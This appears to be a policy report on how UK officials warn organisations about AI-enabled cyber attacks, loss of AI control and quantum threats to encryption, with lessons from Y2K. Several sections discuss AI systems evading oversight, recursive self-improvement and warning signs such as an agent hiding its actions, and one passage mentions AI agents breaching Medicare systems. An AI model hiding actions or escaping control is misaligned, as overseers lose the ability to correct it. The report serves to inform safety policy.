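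First-time certificates rose by 29% in the year to June 2026, compared with 10% in the year before, though the large number of renewals hid most of this change in the totals. The faster growth began in July to September 2025, after the attacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods and before ministers wrote to anybody. This is better evidence than the yearly totals that news of the attacks led some firms to certify, though the growth could also reflect demands from large customers.

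Muncaster reported that no organisation had certified in the past year because a customer asked. In the same data, the number giving that reason fell from 94 in July to September 2023 to six in January to March 2024, and it has been zero since April 2025. CyberSmart thinks this is because the government changed the list of possible answers. Firms can still say that a commercial or government contract required the certificate, and in April to June 2026 about 24% did. Contracts were therefore still leading to many more certifications than the AI warnings visibly were.

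Sign-ups are harder to track. Constantin reported that the Early Warning service had alerted 8,500 organisations to a suspected compromise in the year to August 2026. That figure counts alerted organisations, not new members, so it cannot be used to tell whether anyone joined because of the letter. Ofcom should have better information about the operators it wrote to, if it carried out its plan to check their progress.

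### Warnings from companies that sell the defence

Many signatories of the August letter stand to gain if others follow its advice. They included AI companies and security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The letter asked organisations to use cheaper AI models for routine checks and the most advanced ones for the hardest problems, and asked governments to pay for more defence. Much of this spending would go to the signatories. The security vendor Sophos announced its signature in Peterson's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, published on its own website, where customers would see it.

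The IT consultants who warned about Y2K had a conflict of interest similar to that of AI companies, so ministers kept Action 2000 independent of the IT trade. The consultants were right that the fault was real, but some exaggerated it, and people soon called the whole affair a conspiracy. AI companies could face the same accusation if there are few serious AI-enabled attacks in 2027.

Unlike Y2K consultants, AI companies make the technology they are warning about and know more about it than anyone else, and both differences matter for trust. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) described them as warning that their own technology might soon be used in attacks. A firm that doubted a Y2K consultant could set a computer's clock forward and see what happened, but a firm today cannot test what an unreleased model would do to its network.

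Independent testing is the best answer to this problem. In April the ministers relied on AISI's evaluation of Mythos rather than Anthropic's own description, and five governments' agencies later reached a similar view of the danger. The agencies are not entirely neutral, since their budgets can grow with the threat, but they do not sell AI models. The signatures of banks and of card companies such as Visa and Mastercard also carry some weight, because successful attacks cost them money. Describing its product as dangerous may even hurt an AI company, if the warning leads to stricter rules.

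The AI companies' conflict of interest matters more when judging the remedy than when judging the danger. Installing updates, limiting access and joining Early Warning bring these companies no income, so a firm can follow that advice without trusting them. It should ask for more evidence before buying AI-based defences, such as how many real attacks they stopped in comparable firms and how many false alarms they raised. Project DROMOS is some evidence that AI can find weaknesses, but its published result is a count of possible problems, not of attacks prevented.

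The government could also avoid naming companies' products in its warnings. Kendall and Jarvis cited OpenAI's expansion of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme as a sign that more than one company's models were advancing. They could have made the same point with AISI's test results instead.

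## Warning organisations about AI risks that have no fixed date or agreed remedy

Installing updates and limiting access protect a firm against most attackers, whether or not they use AI. No comparable fix exists for loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Nobody knows whether or when it will happen. British officials have nevertheless warned about it with growing urgency since late 2025.

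### What officials have said

In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, used his annual threat update to raise the possibility that autonomous AI systems could one day evade human control. According to the House of Lords Library, he said he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of "hype and scaremongering". In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked how the government defined loss of control. Narayan (2026) replied in a written answer in March, *Artificial Intelligence*, that models could behave in unforeseen ways and that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously.

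The government went further on 12 October 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it announced three pieces of work that bear on loss of control:

- The NCSC and AISI are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Officials think such an incident could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for.
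- The government will look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.
- It will consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control.

All three are promises to examine a subject, so the announcement gave no organisation a new duty.

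According to the Cabinet Office, Kanishka Narayan, by then the AI minister, also told developers to take their own scientists' warnings seriously, investigate any unexpected model behaviour, and hold back any system whose risks they could not control.

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, gave a separate warning about cyber attacks. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) quoted him as saying it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major attack like a recent one on Australian healthcare. The business press shortened this to "inevitable", as in the headline *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable* (Ingham, 2026). British newspapers had similarly reported the worst case for swine flu as a forecast.

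On 29 November, AISI's two directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. They were "highly uncertain" about this, as quoted in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). They also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

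The letter included AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February every five months or less (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). This is good evidence that models are becoming more capable, but it does not show how likely they are to escape supervision. For that, the directors relied more on the way AI companies now use their own models to build the next ones. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems would develop their successors without human involvement.

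The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the day after the directors wrote, reports that AI agents write code, run experiments and sometimes propose their own ideas, while people still set the research priorities and judge the results. The institute says progress could slow down as well as speed up.

Burnham published the letter on 30 November and discussed it with the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles that he wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work.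 The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told the MPs that he did not wish to be alarmist. He also said that an attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and that its speed suggested the attackers had used AI tools. People were directing those tools, so this was a different problem from loss of control, but a company director who read a short news report could easily have confused the two.

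### What developers could do

Developers already know about the risk. Burnham had called the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier to ask what they were seeing in their own research, and he based his warning partly on their answers.

Developers are most likely to stop at the last two of the seven steps from warning to action, which are finding the money and staff and doing the work. A company that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival that releases one. The government has asked the companies to be transparent and has offered them AISI's help with testing, but it has set no penalty for companies that refuse.

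Organisations could still act now. A developer could decide before it trains a model which test results would stop its release, and tell AISI what they are. A bad result would then be harder to explain away once a launch date was close. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* (Jackson, 2026) addresses the related question of how developers can tell ordinary AI development from the kind that calls for stronger safeguards.

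Developers could also report incidents sooner. After OpenAI's agents breached Australia's Medicare systems, the Australian prime minister complained that the company took too long to reveal it. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, ministers were asked what reporting rules covered the Hugging Face breach and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

Staff who see a danger need to be able to say so. Ingham reported that three former OpenAI safety researchers had accused the company of firing them for raising concerns. If they are right, goodwill alone will not ensure that developers listen to their scientists, as Narayan has asked them to.

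### What operators of essential services could do

Hospitals, power companies and water companies decide what an AI agent may do in their own systems, even though they cannot make a frontier model safer. They could list every agent that can make changes, name a person who can stop each one, and rehearse working without them. They can do this before there is an agreed definition of loss of control.

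The Bill will require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It also covers data centres and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. The government said in 2025 that the Bill would extend the rules to about 1,000 service providers. Reporting near misses would be a further step, and the Cabinet Office has said it will work out the details with the operators.

Near misses are useful because they can reveal a rare danger before it causes harm. Suppose essential services suffer one serious incident with an AI agent every five years on average, and 50 near misses for each serious incident. In any one year, the government would have about an 18% chance of seeing a serious incident but would expect about ten near misses. Reports of those near misses would also give it specific details to pass on to other operators.

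Near-miss reporting works only if operators report honestly, and a hospital may not want to admit that an AI agent nearly shut down its pharmacy system. Organisations in the United States were similarly reluctant to disclose Y2K problems, so the government gave legal protection to statements made in good faith. The British government could do the same for near-miss reports. It would also have to define a near miss narrowly enough that operators do not report every wrong answer from a chatbot.

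### What ordinary firms could do

The October announcement contained no specific request to ordinary firms about loss of control. The cyber minister, Liz Lloyd, did address organisations "large and small", but her remarks were about cyber security.

This restraint seems sensible for most firms. A firm that uses AI only to draft emails has almost nothing to do, but one that lets an AI agent act on its behalf has more to think about. For example, a wholesaler with 30 staff that uses an agent to reorder stock and pay suppliers could cap the size of payments, require a person to approve any change to a supplier's bank details, log what the agent does, and make sure somebody still knows how to place an order by hand.

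These precautions also protect the wholesaler against fraud and ordinary software errors, so its owner can find them worthwhile without believing that loss of control is a real risk. They would do little against a highly capable system that had escaped a developer's control elsewhere, and officials should not suggest otherwise.

Many organisations have not made more basic plans. Ingham reports that 42% of 250 British security chiefs surveyed said their organisation had no formal cyber resilience strategy. Absolute Security, the company behind the survey, sells to this market and may have an interest in a high figure.

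### Setting a deadline when the threat has no date

Quantum computing is another technical threat without a fixed date. Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a practical time but a large enough quantum computer could. Nobody knows when anyone will build one, so governments have had to set their own deadlines for replacing this encryption, whereas the calendar fixed the deadline for Y2K.

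Organisations have a good reason not to wait, because an attacker can copy encrypted data today, store it and read it once a suitable quantum computer exists. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes this tactic as "harvest now, decrypt later". *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that security agencies named it as a leading concern in a G7 warning.

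An organisation can therefore work backwards from a guess at when the threat will arrive. Suppose that a clinic's records must stay secret for 10 years, that replacing its encryption takes five years, and that a code-breaking machine arrives in 12 years. Any record sent under the old encryption more than two years from now would still need to be secret when the machine arrives. The clinic must therefore finish the work within two years, and should have started three years ago. If the machine arrives in 20 years instead, the clinic can wait five years before starting. The deadline depends heavily on the guess, but the clinic can set one without knowing when the machine will arrive.

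Governments and companies have chosen these dates for moving to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers:

| Who | Deadline | What must change |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | 1 January 2027 | New purchases must use quantum-resistant methods |
| Google | 2029 | Its own encryption (an internal target) |
| UK organisations | End of 2030 | Highest-priority systems |
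| US federal agencies | 31 December 2030 | Important systems: how computers agree on secret keys |
| US federal agencies | 31 December 2031 | Important systems: digital signatures, which prove who sent something |
| US federal agencies | 2035 | All remaining systems |

President Trump set the federal dates in an executive order he signed in June 2026. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the order moved the final deadline from 2035 to 2030. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that agencies must move their most important systems by 2030 and 2031 and have until 2035 to finish. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* supports the second account.

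The order also sets much nearer dates. Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems* reports that each agency had 30 days to name a person to lead the work, and that the government's budget office had 90 days to tell agencies to review their inventories and submit plans. A manager will find it harder to put off a task due next month than one due in 2030. The rule on new purchases is also practical, because it applies when an organisation is replacing equipment anyway.

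The British dates have less force because the NCSC is not a regulator, so its timetable is advice for most organisations. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, acknowledged that some people saw the dates as optional, but said, "These aren't optional" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

Whitehouse also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. This figure may overstate progress because it counts traffic rather than organisations. If five of 100 organisations carried 70% of the traffic and only those five had upgraded, the figure would still be 70%. It also leaves out stored files, factory equipment and software signatures. A better measure would be the share of organisations that have listed where they use the old encryption, which is the first thing the American and British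 agencies want them to do.

The traffic figure may be more useful to small firms. Whitehouse said that people who use reputable online services and devices with automatic updates will get the new protection without doing anything. As with Y2K, suppliers can make the changes for customers who have not read a warning.

### An urgent warning without the details

In December 2026, AI made this problem more urgent and harder to explain. On 2 December, NSA (2026) advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move immediately. It said AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting some encryption already in use, but it did not describe them. The NSA and two other American agencies said jointly that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

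Two days before the advisory, Anthropic had published a different result about the mathematics behind two of the new standards meant to replace today's encryption. Anthropic said the method did not break the standards in practice but had left the company "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Whitehouse told journalists that the undisclosed discovery was separate, new and valid, but declined to say which methods it affected.

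Public statements that week differed in urgency. The NSA wanted the switch to post-quantum cryptography accelerated immediately. The NCSC called for urgent action, but on its existing timetable, and Horne, its chief executive, recommended a "measured approach" for most users. Apple, Google, Microsoft and five other companies urged organisations to switch "as soon as possible". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare wrote that it was "a big deal" and that he could not yet give all the details.

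Most of these statements are compatible, since the NSA was addressing operators of secret networks and Horne was addressing everyone. But the director would have had to work that out, and had no way to check the underlying claim. In Lindell and Perry's model, people who are unsure about a warning look for more information. Here officials had good reason to withhold it, because publishing the details could help attackers, so the warning depended almost entirely on trust in its senders.

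The advice was clearer than the threat. The NSA asked organisations to list where they use encryption, decide which systems matter most, and buy equipment they can update later. In *Cryptographic agility* (2026), the NCSC also told organisations to plan for changing their encryption more than once. Anthropic's result illustrates why, since today's replacement encryption may itself need replacing.

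Part of this approach would work for loss of control. The government could set a date by which operators of essential services must list their AI agents and show that they can stop them, even though it cannot say when a dangerous system might appear. Other parts would not work. An organisation replacing its encryption has an approved replacement to install and can tell when it has finished. There is currently no approved fix for loss of control, and the four principles that Burnham wants the G20 to adopt do not yet define when a developer has done enough.

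### How people respond to messages about catastrophe

Some critics fear that warnings about catastrophic AI risk distract people from harms that AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this concern with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi published their analysis plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

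The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw. Because participants saw headlines chosen at random, this is strong evidence that such headlines can raise concern about catastrophe without reducing other worries, at least in survey answers.

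The experiments are much weaker evidence about organisations. People can worry more about two risks at once, but a firm cannot spend the same £20,000 on both. A board that hears a great deal about loss of control might cut its spending on data protection, even if every director remained concerned about both. Headlines, unlike official warnings, also don't usually require any action from the reader. The experiments measured opinions rather than behaviour, and they cannot show whether a tenth warning would have the same effect as the first.

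A government could run a more relevant experiment with operators of essential services. It could send a random half of them a general message about loss of control, and the other half the same message with three specific tasks. Six months later, inspectors could visit some operators from each group and ask for a list of their AI agents and a demonstration of how to stop one. Inspections would avoid the reliance on managers' own accounts that weakened the evidence from the Y2K and pandemic surveys.

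### Whether to warn early

People who favour caution argue that officials who give vague warnings too early will have less credibility when the evidence is strong. McCallum's careful wording suggests that he saw this danger. Anthropic's encryption research provoked a backlash from security experts, who pointed out that usable quantum computers are still years away. Some people also suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to impress investors. Darren Jones, a former minister, said opinion ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

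Jones thought governments had to step in either way. Others argue that waiting for certainty would leave too little time. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that what kept her up at night was how fast AI moved compared with governments. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), three civil society groups noted that researchers had warned about loss of control for more than a decade, and urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Brakel wanted immediate limits in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026).

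Studies of tornado warnings disagree about how much a false alarm damages credibility. They also fit this case poorly, because a tornado warning can be checked within the hour. De Zoete and Burnikell gave no date and stated their uncertainty, so nobody can show next year that they were wrong. That protects AISI from a cry-wolf effect, but it also gives recipients no reason to act this year. The longer nothing happens, the more likely they are to lose interest.

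The disagreement depends partly on how much notice there will be. If preparation takes two years, officials can wait for clear signs of danger that would appear three years before a disaster, but not for signs that would appear only six months before. AISI's measurements suggest that the notice may be shrinking. If the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every eight months, it grows eightfold in two years, compared with about 28-fold if it doubles every five months. By the end of a two-year preparation programme that began today, AI could therefore be much more capable than the planners had assumed. However, the trend might slow, and longer cyber tasks are only an indirect sign of loss of control.

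The burden of the requested action also matters. Asking an operator to list its AI agents is justified even if loss of control is unlikely, because the list takes little effort to make and is useful for other reasons. Stopping the training of a model could cost a developer a great deal of money, so officials need stronger evidence to ask for it, or an agreement that also binds the developer's rivals. An early warning to a few developers and operators also risks less public trust than a national advertising campaign, since far fewer people will remember it if nothing happens.

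Officials could make a vague warning more testable by saying in advance what would change their minds. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply the term "indications and warning" to this problem. Intelligence analysts use it for observable signs, such as troop movements, that they agree to watch for before a crisis. For AI, the signs might include an agent that hides its actions from its operators, or a model that does most of the research on its successor. AISI has begun to set out what evidence would help governments and the public track the second of these. A few companies hold most of that evidence and would need to disclose it to officials.
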